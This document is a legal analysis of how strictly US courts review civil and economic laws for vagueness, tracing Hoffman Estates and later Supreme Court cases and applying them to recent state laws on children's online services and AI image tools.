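# How strictly US courts review civil and economic laws for vagueness, and what that means for state AI laws

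## The vagueness rule and the Hoffman Estates standard

Under the void-for-vagueness rule of US constitutional law, courts strike down a law, or refuse to apply it, when it is too unclear. The rule rests on the Due Process Clauses of the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, which bar the federal government and the states from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. Courts require the most clarity from criminal laws and from laws that touch speech or other constitutional rights, and less from civil rules for business. Many state laws on artificial intelligence are civil rules for business, so the extent of that leniency can affect whether they survive a vagueness challenge. The leading statement of this sliding standard is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982), a case about a store that sold pipes and rolling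 papers.

The vagueness rule requires laws to give fair notice and to protect against arbitrary enforcement. Fair notice means that people of ordinary intelligence have a reasonable chance to find out what the law forbids or requires. To protect against arbitrary enforcement, a law must give officials a standard to apply. Without one, police, prosecutors and juries end up making policy choices that belong to the legislature.

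*Incoherent and Indefensible*, McCarl's 2014 critique of the doctrine, describes a case in which a law failed on both counts. In 1969, police in Jacksonville, Florida, arrested two black men and two white women who were driving to a nightclub and charged them with "prowling by auto." The city's vagrancy ordinance covered "habitual loafers" and people "wandering or strolling around" without a lawful purpose. People could not tell from those words whether an evening drive was a crime, and the police could use them against anyone they disliked. The Supreme Court struck down the ordinance in *Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972).

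The vagueness rule also applies to civil laws. In *Giaccio v. Pennsylvania* (1966), the Court struck down a statute that let juries charge court costs to defendants they had acquitted. Pennsylvania argued that the statute was civil, but the Court answered that a state cannot avoid due process by labeling a law civil. In *A.B. Small v. American Sugar* (1925), the Court refused to apply a vague federal ban on unreasonable prices in a private contract dispute. It had already struck down the same ban in a criminal case.

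A challenger can attack an unclear law in two ways. In an as-applied challenge, it argues that the law is invalid when used against its own conduct. In a facial challenge, it argues that the law, or one provision of it, is invalid in general. A company that sues before the state has tried to enforce the law against it (a pre-enforcement challenge) has few facts about enforcement to show a judge, so it will often argue that the law is invalid on its face, as Flipside did.

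### The store and the ordinance

The Flipside, a store in Hoffman Estates, Illinois, sold records, jewelry, novelties and smoking accessories. In February 1978 the village passed an ordinance requiring a license to sell any item "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs." The license cost $150, and applicants and their sales staff had to swear they had no drug convictions. The store had to record the name and address of everyone who bought a covered item, in a register open to the police, and could not sell such items to minors. Violations carried fines of $10 to $500, and each day counted as a separate offense.

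The village attorney wrote guidelines explaining which goods required a license under the ordinance. Roach clips, which hold the end of a marijuana cigarette, always required one. Rolling paper required one if it had a colorful design, but not if it was white. Pipes required one only if they were displayed near roach clips, colored paper or literature encouraging drug use. When Flipside's owner asked which goods the ordinance covered, the attorney advised him to clear out one section of the store "for his protection," and he did. Flipside did not apply for a license or use the village's procedure for requesting an interpretive rule. It sued in federal court.

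The trial court upheld the ordinance, but the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, reversed. It found the wording unclear about whether the ordinance covered items such as ordinary pipes, or paper clips sold next to *Rolling Stone* magazine. It feared that officials would use the "marketed" test against people with alternative lifestyles, and it thought that neither guidelines nor administrative review could fix the problem.

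The Supreme Court reversed in turn, without dissent. Justice Marshall's opinion faults the appeals court for asking its questions in the wrong order. On a facial challenge, a court should begin with overbreadth: does the law reach a substantial amount of constitutionally protected conduct? Here the court counts the law's ambiguous reach as well as its clear reach, since people who cannot see the line stay well back from it. The ordinance passed. It regulated the sale of pipes and clips and left the sale of books alone, the store had only a slight speech interest in how it arranged its merchandise, and a government may ban speech that proposes an illegal transaction. (Justice White agreed with the result but would have skipped this step, because the appeals court had never discussed overbreadth.)

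The Court held that a court should next consider vagueness and, if the law reaches no protected conduct, uphold a facial challenge only if the law is "impermissibly vague in all of its applications." Someone whose own conduct the law clearly covers cannot complain that it is unclear for others. A court should therefore examine the challenger's conduct before considering hypothetical applications of the law.

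Flipside's own conduct hurt its vagueness challenge. "Designed for use" covered at least those items whose built-in features suit them mainly to illegal drugs. The store's co-operator admitted selling roach clips, and the police chief testified that he had never seen one used for anything except smoking cannabis. "Marketed for use" was even clearer, since a retailer can hardly market goods for a purpose without intending it. Flipside had displayed *High Times* and the *Marijuana Grower's Guide* close to pipes and colored papers, in a section with a sign restricting "head supplies" to adults.

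The Court was more relaxed about arbitrary enforcement. Testimony from the attorney who drafted the ordinance, the village president and the police chief showed confusion about which items it covered and heavy reliance on the "judgment" of police officers. The Court conceded that the risk of discriminatory enforcement was not insignificant. But it held that the main question in a facial challenge to a business regulation is fair warning, and that nobody could have evidence of discriminatory enforcement before the ordinance was enforced. A year later, in *Kolender v. Lawson*, a case about people stopped on the street, the Court called guidelines for law enforcement the more important half of the doctrine. Under *Hoffman Estates*, a business that sues before a law is enforced gets much less protection from that half.

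### What moves the standard

Later courts quote *Hoffman Estates* mostly for a passage on how much clarity the Constitution requires. The answer depends on the kind of law, and the Court named these considerations:

1. Economic regulation faces a less strict test. Its subject matter is often narrow, and the Court expects businesses, which have to plan carefully, to read the relevant law before they act.
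2. A business may be able to settle a doubt by asking, or by using an administrative process. The Court offered this as a further reason for going easier on economic regulation.
3. Laws with civil penalties get more tolerance than laws with criminal ones, because the consequences of unclear wording are less severe.
4. A scienter requirement, meaning that the violator must have acted with a stated mental state such as knowledge or intent, may reduce a law's vagueness, especially on the side of notice.
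5. A threat to constitutional rights, such as free speech or association, calls for a stricter test. The Court called this "perhaps the most important factor" and gave no reason for it in the passage, though earlier decisions had stressed the danger of deterring protected conduct.

The Court did not explain how these considerations combine, or how much vagueness a "less strict" test allows. In *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, a 2021 study of how courts have used the framework, Rice found that courts disagree even on basic combinations. When an economic regulation carries criminal penalties, some courts apply the strict test because the law is criminal, while most apply the lenient one because it governs business.

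It is also uncertain how often the choice of test decides a case. Rice knew of no appellate court that had reversed a vagueness ruling for failing to state which level of review applied. But the choice plainly matters sometimes. In a 1994 case against the Illinois Racing Board, the Seventh Circuit said the rule at issue would be "seriously deficient" if it governed the daily affairs of the general public.

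Summaries of *Hoffman Estates* often leave out the passage right after this list. The ordinance nominally imposed only civil penalties, but the village conceded that it was "quasi-criminal," and the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that its "prohibitory and stigmatizing effect may warrant a relatively strict test." In a footnote, the Court explained that the village had stipulated that it wanted to discourage use of the items. It added that few retailers would want to brand themselves as sellers of drug paraphernalia, and few customers would sign a register that the police could read. The Court then upheld the ordinance under the test appropriate to "either a quasi-criminal or a criminal law."

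The village won under a strict test. Lawyers who cite the case to show that courts review civil business rules leniently are citing a real statement of the law, but that much-quoted sentence about economic regulation made no difference to the result.

A company challenging a civil law with heavy fines would most naturally rely on the quasi-criminal passage, but how much it would help is less clear. The Court said only that a quasi-criminal law "may" warrant stricter review, and it never said when a civil law counts as quasi-criminal. Its reasons were the law's stigma and its aim of discouraging a trade, and the fine was at most $500 a day. A company that points only to the size of a fine is therefore asking courts to extend the case, which some have refused to do. In the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's suit against the college company ITT Educational Services, a federal court in Indiana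 held in 2015 that steep fines alone do not make a statute quasi-criminal. Rice reports that other courts have applied the category to nearly any civil law with severe consequences. The Supreme Court has treated possible harm to a corporation's reputation as a reason for closer review, though in a case about broadcasters, where speech was also at stake.

### Must a law be vague in every application?

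If courts took the all-applications requirement literally, facial challenges would almost never succeed, since nearly any law clearly applies to some conduct. The Supreme Court rejected the literal version in *Johnson v. United States* (2015).

The case concerned the Armed Career Criminal Act, a federal sentencing law. A felon caught with a gun normally faced at most ten years in prison, but one with three earlier convictions for a "violent felony" faced at least fifteen. The definition of that term ended with a catch-all, known as the residual clause, for any crime that involves "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another." Judges had to apply the clause to an imagined "ordinary case" of the crime, regardless of what the defendant had actually done. The statute gave no way to tell what an ordinary case was, such as whether ordinary witness tampering involves a bribe or a threat,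 and it did not specify how much risk was enough. After trying four times to make sense of the clause, the Court held that the two uncertainties together violated due process.

The government replied that the clause could not be vague in all its applications because some crimes are clearly dangerous. Justice Scalia, writing for the Court, answered that it had struck down vague laws before even though they clearly covered some conduct. In 1921 it struck down a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices, though a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would surely be unreasonable. In 1971 it struck down an ordinance against annoying passers-by on the sidewalk, though spitting in someone's face is surely annoying. Scalia called the supposed requirement that a law be vague in all its applications "a tautology," because once a court holds a law vague, it is vague in all of them.

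Much of *Hoffman Estates* survives *Johnson*, in part because Scalia's opinion never mentions the case. The Court also did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real-world conduct, and it quoted a 1913 antitrust decision saying that people's fates often depend on "estimating rightly" some matter of degree. It objected to applying such a standard to a crime that a judge had to imagine. Most business regulation avoids this problem because it applies to what a particular firm did. When the Court extended *Johnson* to a gun statute in *United States v. Davis* (2019), the dissent argued that this statute applied to the defendant's current conduct and so lacked the defect.

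The status of the rule about the challenger's own conduct is less clear. Read strictly, *Johnson* rejects the idea that a clear case somewhere saves a vague provision. *Hoffman Estates* holds more narrowly that a law that reaches no protected conduct survives a facial challenge if it is reasonably clear as applied to the challenger. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Sessions, Attorney General v. Dimaya* (2018) cast doubt on that rule too. James Dimaya, a lawful permanent resident with two burglary convictions, faced deportation under a clause much like the one in *Johnson*. Justice Thomas argued in dissent that burglary clearly fell within it. The majority answered that burglary was not such a clear case and that, in any event, a clear case does not rescue a vague provision. Read literally, the second answer would let challengers win even when the law plainly covers their own conduct. But the Court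 did not need to go that far, and it did not overrule *Hoffman Estates*.

*Hoffman Estates* and *Johnson* conflict less than they seem to. A footnote in *Hoffman Estates* explains the all-applications test as a search for laws in which "no standard of conduct is specified at all." That phrase comes from *Coates v. Cincinnati*, the 1971 sidewalk decision that Scalia used against the literal test. An ordinance against being annoying has a few obvious violations but still sets no standard. After *Johnson*, the most sensible reading is probably that a challenger need not rule out every clear application, but must show that the provision sets no usable standard. Uncertainty about borderline cases is not enough, and a business whose own conduct is plainly covered is at a serious disadvantage.

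Facial vagueness challenges rarely succeed. McCarl, writing the year before *Johnson*, counted four criminal laws that the Supreme Court had struck down as facially vague since the New Deal, excluding speech cases. Three concerned vagrancy or loitering and one concerned abortion. McCarl thinks economic regulation has survived mostly because the Court generally stopped second-guessing economic legislation after the 1930s, and not because the laws were clear. That seems right as history, but the ban on unreasonable prices that the Court struck down in 1921 was also economic regulation, and the Court still treats that decision as good law. Being classed as economic regulation therefore makes a law more likely to survive a vagueness challenge but doesn't guarantee it.

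### Are civil penalties milder?

In *Dimaya* the government also argued that deportation is a civil matter, so a clause too vague to support a prison sentence might still support a removal order. Five justices rejected the argument, but they disagreed about why.

Justice Kagan, writing for four justices, treated deportation as a special case. The Court had tested deportation laws by the criminal standard since 1951 because removal can amount to lifelong "banishment or exile." Her approach keeps the general distinction between civil and criminal laws from *Hoffman Estates* but makes an exception for one especially grave civil penalty.

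Justice Gorsuch, the fifth vote, would have gone further. He argued that if severity matters, courts should also consider the civil laws that take people's homes, strip them of professional licenses, confine them indefinitely or impose fines far beyond any harm done. Many of these penalties are harsher than the punishment for a misdemeanor, and some are harsher than the punishment for a felony. He saw no good reason why Congress should have to speak more clearly to deport someone than to take away the business license that supports a family. He also noted that nineteenth-century courts refused to apply vague civil statutes as well as criminal ones. In 1842, for example, a Pennsylvania court found the rules for a bank's shareholder elections so uncertain that no valid election could take place under them. In his view, the Due Process Clause will not often require less notice in a civil case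 than in a criminal one. No other justice joined that part of his opinion, so it is an argument for changing the standard and does not state current law.

Rice agrees with Gorsuch about penalties and thinks the other fixed categories are no better. Courts have no settled definition of an "economic" law. They have applied the label to a ban on teachers' romances with students, a bankruptcy rule for consumer debtors, and a federal anti-kickback law, but not to a commercial bribery law. Rice also rejects the Court's reasons for the category. A law can have a narrow subject and still be unclear, as a ban on behaving "moronically" in one particular park on July 4 would be. Reading a law in advance does not help if the text has no ascertainable meaning, and not every agency will answer questions. Rice would replace all the categories with two steps. A court would first set the level of review by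 the severity of the penalties, then adjust it for what the regulated group can understand, demanding less precision in rules for specialists and more in rules for children.

The old distinction between civil and criminal law can reasonably be defended, and Rice concedes that it is "a sensible rule of thumb" in most cases. A criminal conviction can bring prison and a lasting record, which an ordinary civil fine does not. The rule also spares judges from ranking every penalty against every other, as Rice's first step would require. They would have to decide, for example, whether losing a license for a year is worse than a week in jail. Courts also already make exceptions to the rule for quasi-criminal laws and deportation. Laws cannot avoid matters of degree, and a business with lawyers and experience of its trade is better placed to judge them than the motorists arrested under Jacksonville's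 vagrancy ordinance.

That defense holds up for moderate fines on companies that know their field, where Rice's method would also lead to lenient review. It weakens as the penalty grows, because it depends on mistakes costing little. When a civil fine could put a company out of business, both Rice and Gorsuch would require something like the clarity of a criminal statute. *Hoffman Estates* allows a court to do the same by calling the law quasi-criminal, but does not require it to.

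## What intent requirements, agency guidance and advance clarification can cure

States defending a law against a vagueness challenge often point to something besides the disputed words: an intent requirement, guidance from the enforcing agency, or a chance to ask for clarification before acting. *Hoffman Estates* gives some support to all three. An intent requirement mainly helps with fair notice, because it spares people who did not know what they were doing. Written guidance can help with notice and can also limit arbitrary enforcement, since it gives officials and businesses the same standard. A chance to ask helps with notice but leaves officials free to decide the answer.

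### Intent requirements

A scienter requirement gives notice when it requires a person to know a fact. A retailer who markets pipes for smoking marijuana by placing them next to a guide to growing it knows that he is marketing them for that use. He knows the fact that brings him under the ordinance, even if he has never heard of the ordinance.

In *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2012), a U.S. Supreme Court case about indecency on television, Justice Kennedy explained that a rule is vague when it is unclear which fact the government has to prove, not merely because that fact may be hard to prove.

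Scienter does little about that second problem. Suppose a law banned the knowing sale of "bad" toys. A toymaker could know the paint, the price and every complaint from parents, and still not know whether the toy was bad. The word "knowing" wouldn't restrain officials much either, because a prosecutor who had decided that the toy was bad could easily show that the company knew all about it.

### California's children's design code

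In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, decided on March 12, 2026, by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, California tried to use scienter to cure the vagueness of an undefined harm. The state's legislature had unanimously passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022. The act covers businesses whose online services people under 18 are likely to use. The state attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $7,500 for an intentional one, so a negligent practice that affected a million children could cost a company $2.5 billion.

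NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued before the Act took effect. A federal trial court twice issued a preliminary injunction against the whole Act, and the March ruling came on the state's second appeal.

The vagueness dispute concerned five provisions. One bars a business from using a child's personal information in a way it "knows, or has reason to know, is materially detrimental" to a child's physical health, mental health or well-being. Three others restrict profiling children by default, collecting or sharing data that a service does not need, and reusing data for a new purpose. Each of these three has an exception that can depend on whether the business has a "compelling reason" to think the practice is in "the best interests of children." The fifth restricts dark patterns, interfaces that undermine a user's ability to choose. Among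 other things, a business may not use them to lead a child to take any action that it has reason to know is materially detrimental to the child.

California first argued that the words have a plain meaning, and that "material detriment" is meaningful harm to a child's physical state, mental state or overall health and happiness. Its examples were using a child's data to connect the child with an abuser, or to recommend tobacco, alcohol or gambling. The court thought these were extreme cases and asked about sleep loss, distraction and hurt feelings. If a video service suggests another episode at bedtime, some children will sleep less, and the Act doesn't explain how to tell whether that loss is "material." The Act does define dark patterns, but the definition describes the interface and doesn't specify the harm.

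The state's second argument came from family law, where California judges use the "best interests of the child" to decide custody, guardianship and delinquency cases. The court accepted that the standard is clear enough there. But a family judge applies it to one child, after hearing evidence about that child's life, and California courts reject bright-line rules in this area. A business would have to decide in advance, without such evidence, what is best for every child who might use its service. The court's distinction seems right, because in family court the phrase gets most of its meaning from the hearing, and the Act adopted the phrase without the hearing.

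California's third argument relied on the Act's scienter requirement. "Reason to know" is a familiar legal term for what a person of ordinary intelligence would infer from the information they have. The state said that a business therefore had to act only on what it already knew, and that the dark-patterns rule would not apply if it knew of no harm. The court had accepted similar reasoning in earlier drug cases. One involved a Montana paraphernalia law, and another a federal ban on possessing or distributing pseudoephedrine, a decongestant, with reasonable cause to believe that someone would make illegal drugs from it. In those cases the defendants needed to know only objective facts about how someone would use the goods. Under the California Act, a business had to know that its practice would cause "material detriment," a term whose meaning was unsettled. A company with a study showing that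 its recommendations reduced teenagers' sleep by twenty minutes a night would still not know whether it was breaking the law.

The Ninth Circuit also thought a company could be liable for the reaction of any single child among millions, because the Act refers to detriment to "a child" or "the child." Among that many users, almost any design will upset somebody or keep somebody awake. Whether the company has broken the law then depends on which of those harms a regulator chooses to call material.

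That part of the reasoning is open to question. The court said only that the singular "child" suggests this reading, and a California court could instead limit the Act to harms that an ordinary child is likely to suffer. Words of degree are also common in laws, and the Supreme Court in *Johnson* did not doubt standards such as "substantial risk" when they apply to real conduct. The bigger problem is probably "well-being," which could include almost anything that makes a child less happy.

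The court also did not examine whether the Act clearly covered anything NetChoice's members were doing, as *Hoffman Estates* would normally require for a law that reaches no protected conduct. It relied on a 1999 plurality opinion that allows a facial challenge when vagueness "permeates" a law. It noted that vagueness calls for particular care when speech is involved, but did not decide how much speech these five provisions restrict. The ruling is therefore less certain to help a company challenging a law that affects only business conduct.

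The court found that the vagueness challenges to the five provisions were likely to succeed, so it kept the injunction against only those provisions and vacated the rest of it. NetChoice had not built the factual record needed to show that the Act's coverage definition violates the First Amendment on its face. The same was true of a rule requiring businesses to estimate users' ages or give everyone the privacy protections meant for children. Both questions went back to the trial court. A separate duty to report on risks to children stayed blocked under a 2024 ruling.

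### Two rulings that went the other way

Three months later, in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), the Sixth Circuit rejected a vagueness challenge to an Ohio law that has no intent requirement. The law requires social media companies to get a parent's consent before a child under 16 opens an account. It applies to platforms that target children or are "reasonably anticipated to be accessed by children," and it lists eleven factors that the attorney general or a court may consider, such as music, subject matter and the age of models. Penalties start at up to $1,000 a day and can rise to $10,000 a day. The trial court had found that the law was vague and violated free speech.

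The appeals court, which covers Ohio and three other states, reversed by two votes to one, but the two judges in the majority gave different reasons for rejecting the vagueness claim. Judge Clay accepted that some operators might not be able to tell whether the law covered them, especially since officials could consider factors beyond the eleven. But NetChoice had not named any social media company that could credibly doubt whether it was covered. Goodreads, for example, hosts discussions among teenage readers, and TikTok and YouTube have special services for children under 13. Clay therefore concluded that the law was not vague in all its applications.

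Judge Batchelder thought the phrase about children's access was clear by itself, so it did not matter whether the list of factors was clear. She also questioned whether Clay's all-applications rule survives *Johnson*. The dissenting judge would have struck the law down on free speech grounds and did not reach vagueness. NetChoice indicated it would appeal (So 2026, *Split Cincinnati court rules to reinstate Ohio law on parental consent*).

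In *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Bonta*, decided on August 5, 2026, the Northern District of California briefly considered a vagueness challenge to another California law, which limits children to one hour a day of "addictive" personalized feeds unless a "verified parent" changes the setting. YouTube objected that the law never defines "verified" and that the word could cover many different procedures. The judge had already found no likely violation of YouTube's speech rights, so he considered the vagueness claim on the facts of the case. He relied on a legal dictionary, which defines "verify" as to establish that something is true, and held that this was clear enough. He denied the companies an injunction.

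These results are more consistent than they first appear. Whether children use a platform is a question of fact, and the Ninth Circuit observed that online businesses often already have data on it. Whether an adult is a particular child's parent is also a question of fact, even if companies disagree about the best way to check. Platforms may find these facts hard to establish, but they know what they need to find out. By contrast, a company could not determine whether hurt feelings count as a material detriment by collecting more data, because the answer depends on what the term means.

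The courts differed on method. Under Clay's test, California's rule on material detriment might well have survived, because using a child's data to promote gambling is an obvious violation. The Ninth Circuit did not treat obvious violations as enough to uphold the rule. On that point its approach is closer to *Johnson*, while the Sixth Circuit judges followed *Hoffman Estates* more closely by looking at the challengers' own businesses.

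### Agency guidance and limiting constructions

The U.S. Supreme Court said in a footnote to *Hoffman Estates* that a federal court hearing a facial challenge to a state law must consider any limiting construction that a state court or the enforcing agency has offered. The federal court does not have to accept every construction it considers. A state's highest court has the final word on what a state law means, but an agency may misread the law or change its mind.

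The U.S. Supreme Court relied heavily on the village attorney's guidelines in that case. The ordinance didn't mention roach clips, but the guidelines did, and the Court treated the two together as an explicit rule about roach clips. The guidelines were in writing, and the store received a copy before it sued. They sorted goods by things anyone could see, such as the color of the paper or what stood next to a pipe, so a shopkeeper and a police officer could apply the same test. The Court added that the village could still adopt regulations to narrow the ordinance further, and that such regulations will often be enough to clarify an economic law.

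A limiting construction has to narrow the law, though. California's reading of "material detriment" as "meaningful harm" replaced one word of degree with another. It gave a company no more help than the statute did in deciding whether sleep loss counts. A regulation that listed the harms that count, or set a threshold for them, would have answered the vagueness claim much better.

A promise to enforce a law sensibly is weaker still, because it does not tell anyone what the law forbids and officials can withdraw it. The U.S. Supreme Court considered such a promise in *Fox*. The case also shows how an agency can deprive people of fair notice by changing its position.

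Federal law bans indecent broadcasts, and the Federal Communications Commission enforces the ban during the day and early evening. In 2001 the Commission published guidance telling broadcasters that one major factor in judging indecency was whether a program dwelt on sexual or excretory material or repeated it at length, and that a passing reference weighed against a finding of indecency. Fox then aired two live awards shows that included unscripted swearing, by the singer Cher in 2002 and the television personality Nicole Richie in 2003. In February 2003 ABC showed an actress's bare buttocks for about seven seconds in the police drama *NYPD Blue*.

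In 2004, after the singer Bono swore at the Golden Globes, the Commission announced that even a single expletive could be indecent. It then applied its new approach to the earlier Fox and ABC broadcasts and fined 45 ABC stations $27,500 each, or nearly $1.24 million in total.

The Court set aside the orders because neither network had fair notice. The government pointed to a 1960 statement that televised nudity might raise "a serious question," but the Court found this too isolated and ambiguous to support a fine of more than $1 million. The Commission had also once excused thirty seconds of nude buttocks as "very brief." The government argued that Fox had no problem because the Commission had not fined it and had promised not to hold the broadcasts against it later. The Court rejected this argument because the Commission still had legal power to count the broadcasts when setting a future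 penalty, and due process does not leave people to depend on an official's generosity.

The Court said that such an abrupt change would deny fair notice on any subject, though the case for relief was stronger because speech was involved. But it ruled only on the past broadcasts. It vacated an appeals court judgment that had struck down the Commission's entire indecency policy as vague, and it left the Commission free to keep or revise its new policy. A company that relied on old guidance can use *Fox* to resist a penalty, but not to have the underlying law struck down.

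The same protection exists for ordinary business rules. In *General Electric Company v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1995), the agency had penalized the company for distilling contaminated solvent without permission. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agency decisions, accepted the agency's reading of its own rules as permissible but threw out the penalty because the company could not have learned of that reading from the rules.

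### Asking first, and time to cure

A business can get that warning by asking for it. In *Hoffman Estates*, a separate village ordinance let any interested person petition for an interpretive rule and, if officials refused, take the matter to a village committee. Nobody had obtained such a rule for drug paraphernalia, and the village attorney said this was because nobody had yet applied for a license.

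The store's owner asked informally instead, and the attorney advised him to clear one section of the store. According to Flipside, the goods he removed included pipes and rolling papers, but also earrings, key chains, mirrors and tobacco snuff. He learned how to stay out of trouble but not which goods the law covered, so an official's answer may not clarify much. An official who gives such cautious advice takes little risk, while the business loses sales that the law may allow.

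The U.S. Supreme Court has said that a business "may have the ability" to clarify a rule by asking, which is one reason to review the rule leniently. This is weaker than the duty to inquire that lawyers sometimes describe. The reason does not apply if no official has authority to answer or the responsible office refuses. Courts may still review the law leniently because it governs business or carries only civil penalties, but its text has to give notice of what it requires.

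An answer is also less useful when the law contains no standard. If "material detriment" means whatever the attorney general's office says when a company calls, the office is writing the rule, and the risk of arbitrary enforcement remains. Asking works best when the law clearly covers some conduct and the doubt is about a borderline case, such as a shop that sells plain pipes. A company that follows a written answer should at least have a strong *Fox* argument if the agency later changes its position and seeks a penalty for what the company did before the change.

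Some laws include a notice-and-cure period, which gives a business time to fix a violation after officials point it out. This makes the consequences of a mistake less severe, and courts tolerate more vagueness when the consequences are milder. But unlike a definition, a cure period doesn't clarify what the law requires before a company acts, so the company may still have to guess.

Clay thought the 90-day cure period in Ohio's law was "not all that helpful." It covered only operators already in "substantial compliance," a term the law did not define. To use it, a company had to have understood that the law applied and done much of what the law required. A cure period open to every business would help more, because a letter naming the offending practice gives clear notice of the state's position from that day on. The attorney general would still choose which practices to write letters about.

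California's design code also had a 90-day cure period, but the Ninth Circuit blocked that provision in 2024 because its wording depended on the risk-reporting duty. The trial court then concluded that the whole Act was invalid without it, since the legislature had passed the bill only after adding a 45-day cure period and extending it to 90 days. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit found that history inconclusive, because the same amendments had made many other changes to the bill, and sent the question back. NetChoice had also argued that without the cure period the Act would punish companies regardless of fault. The court was not persuaded on the record it had, since the state would apparently still have to prove negligence or intent.

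## When a law affects speech

A business that cannot tell when a rule applies usually avoids some lawful activity to be safe. A shop that stops selling lawful pipes bears most of the loss itself. When the activity is speech, the public also loses things it was entitled to read or hear, and nobody can count the articles that cautious writers never published. The public's loss is the usual reason courts review speech laws more strictly for vagueness.

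Companies that carry other people's speech face especially strong pressure to play safe. In 2025 the social media company X challenged a Minnesota law against election deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of people). X called the law "so vague and unintelligible" that platforms could not follow it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk’s X lawsuit alleges Minnesota’s ‘deepfake’ ban censors free speech*. X said a platform risks criminal penalties if it keeps a borderline post, while "there is no penalty for erring on the side of too much censorship." X was arguing its own case, but the incentive is real because a platform earns almost nothing from any single post and so loses little by deleting one.

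### The stricter test and its limits

Courts usually cite *Grayned v. Rockford* (1972) for the stricter test. In 1969 about 200 people demonstrated outside a high school in Rockford, Illinois, over its treatment of black students. Richard Grayned was among those convicted under an ordinance against willfully making noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" classes at an adjacent school. Justice Marshall, who later wrote *Hoffman Estates*, explained that unclear laws affecting basic freedoms lead people to "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than they would if its boundaries were clear.

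The Court then upheld the noise ordinance. Illinois courts had read similar words narrowly, so Marshall expected them to require an actual or imminent disturbance. The ordinance also applied only next to a school and during school hours, and people can observe whether noise is disrupting a class. Even the stricter test doesn't require perfect precision. Grayned won on a companion ordinance against picketing near schools because it exempted labor disputes and so favored one subject over others, not because it was vague.

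Unclear wording helped defeat the Communications Decency Act in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997). The Act made it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to knowingly send "indecent" material to a minor online or to display "patently offensive" material where minors could see it. Congress defined neither term. Justice Stevens doubted that a speaker could safely assume that a serious discussion of birth control or prison rape was legal.

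The government replied that "patently offensive" came from the Court's own test for obscenity. Stevens answered that other parts of that test limit the phrase. For example, state law must specifically define the sexual conduct, and works of serious value are exempt. Congress had borrowed the phrase without those limits, much as California later borrowed "best interests of children" without the family court hearing.

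In *Reno*, the Court struck down provisions of the Act under the First Amendment. Stevens treated the Act's ambiguities as evidence that it would suppress too much speech among adults, but he expressly left open whether it violated due process. The case is therefore not a vagueness ruling, though lawyers often cite it as one.

*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) limits how much the stricter test helps speakers. A human rights group wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the United States lists as a terrorist organization, to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. Federal law made it a crime, punishable by up to 15 years in prison, to knowingly give such organizations "training" or "expert advice or assistance." The Ninth Circuit had found those terms vague. All nine justices disagreed, because teaching people to use international law is plainly training.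 Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the *Hoffman Estates* rule about the challenger's own conduct applies to claims of unfair notice even when speech is at stake. The Court also held, by six votes to three, that banning this teaching did not violate the First Amendment.

The Court also tolerates vague wording when the government awards money. *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998) concerned a statute that required a federal arts agency to consider "general standards of decency" when awarding grants. Justice O'Connor called the terms "undeniably opaque" and said they could raise serious vagueness concerns in a criminal law. The Court still upheld the statute, because an artist who is denied a grant remains free to make the work. A state that used similar words to choose which AI projects to fund would probably get the same leeway, but a state that fined developers under those words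 would not.

### Vague, overbroad or unjustified

Challengers to speech laws often combine three claims that require different proof:

- A law is vague if people cannot tell what it covers.
- A law is overbroad if it prohibits a substantial amount of protected speech, compared with what it can lawfully prohibit. A ban on all criticism of the governor would be overbroad, though perfectly clear.
- A law fails First Amendment scrutiny if the state cannot justify the burden on speech. When a law targets speech for its content, the state usually has to show that the law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. For a law that burdens speech without targeting its content, the state needs a substantial interest and must not burden much more speech than necessary.

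Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification," which took effect on August 1, 2026, shows how the claims differ. It targets companies that offer tools for altering or generating a picture of an identifiable person to show an intimate part not shown in the original. The result must be realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to that person. The list of intimate parts includes the inner thigh and the "breast of a human being," according to Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on*. The ban allows tools that require substantial human skill. Penalties can reach $500,000 per violation.

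Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the image generator Grok Imagine, sued to block the ban. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office answered the company's objections one by one in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

A tool that turns a prom photo into a realistic nude clearly breaks the law, so a vagueness claim would have to start from less certain cases, such as satire. xAI gave the example of a male politician shown as a shirtless strongman. Minnesota first replied that such a picture is acceptable if people make it without automatic tools, which implies that the ban covers an AI version. It then said that the ban "fully exempts parody and satire" because nobody would take them for fact. The ban might or might not cover a photorealistic joke. How much human skill counts as "substantial" is also a matter of degree, since ordinary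 photo editors now include AI features.

Those doubts probably wouldn't make the law void, even under the stricter test. The words "identifiable" and "realistic" describe what a company should look for in a picture, unlike "material detriment" in the California case. Minnesota also asked the federal judge to refer any real doubt about "intimate part" to the state's supreme court, which could issue a binding, narrower interpretation. Under *Holder*, a company whose tool plainly produced nude images of real people would have trouble using the satire cases to challenge the law as vague.

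Overbreadth is a more natural objection than vagueness. xAI pointed to pictures with no nudity, pictures made with the subject's consent, and pictures of medical or artistic value. Minnesota said the law allows a photograph of a swimmer in a speedo, but bans using an AI tool to put the same man in a speedo when he was fully clothed in the original photograph. This answer makes the law clearer but also broader, so a state's defense against a vagueness claim can strengthen an overbreadth claim.

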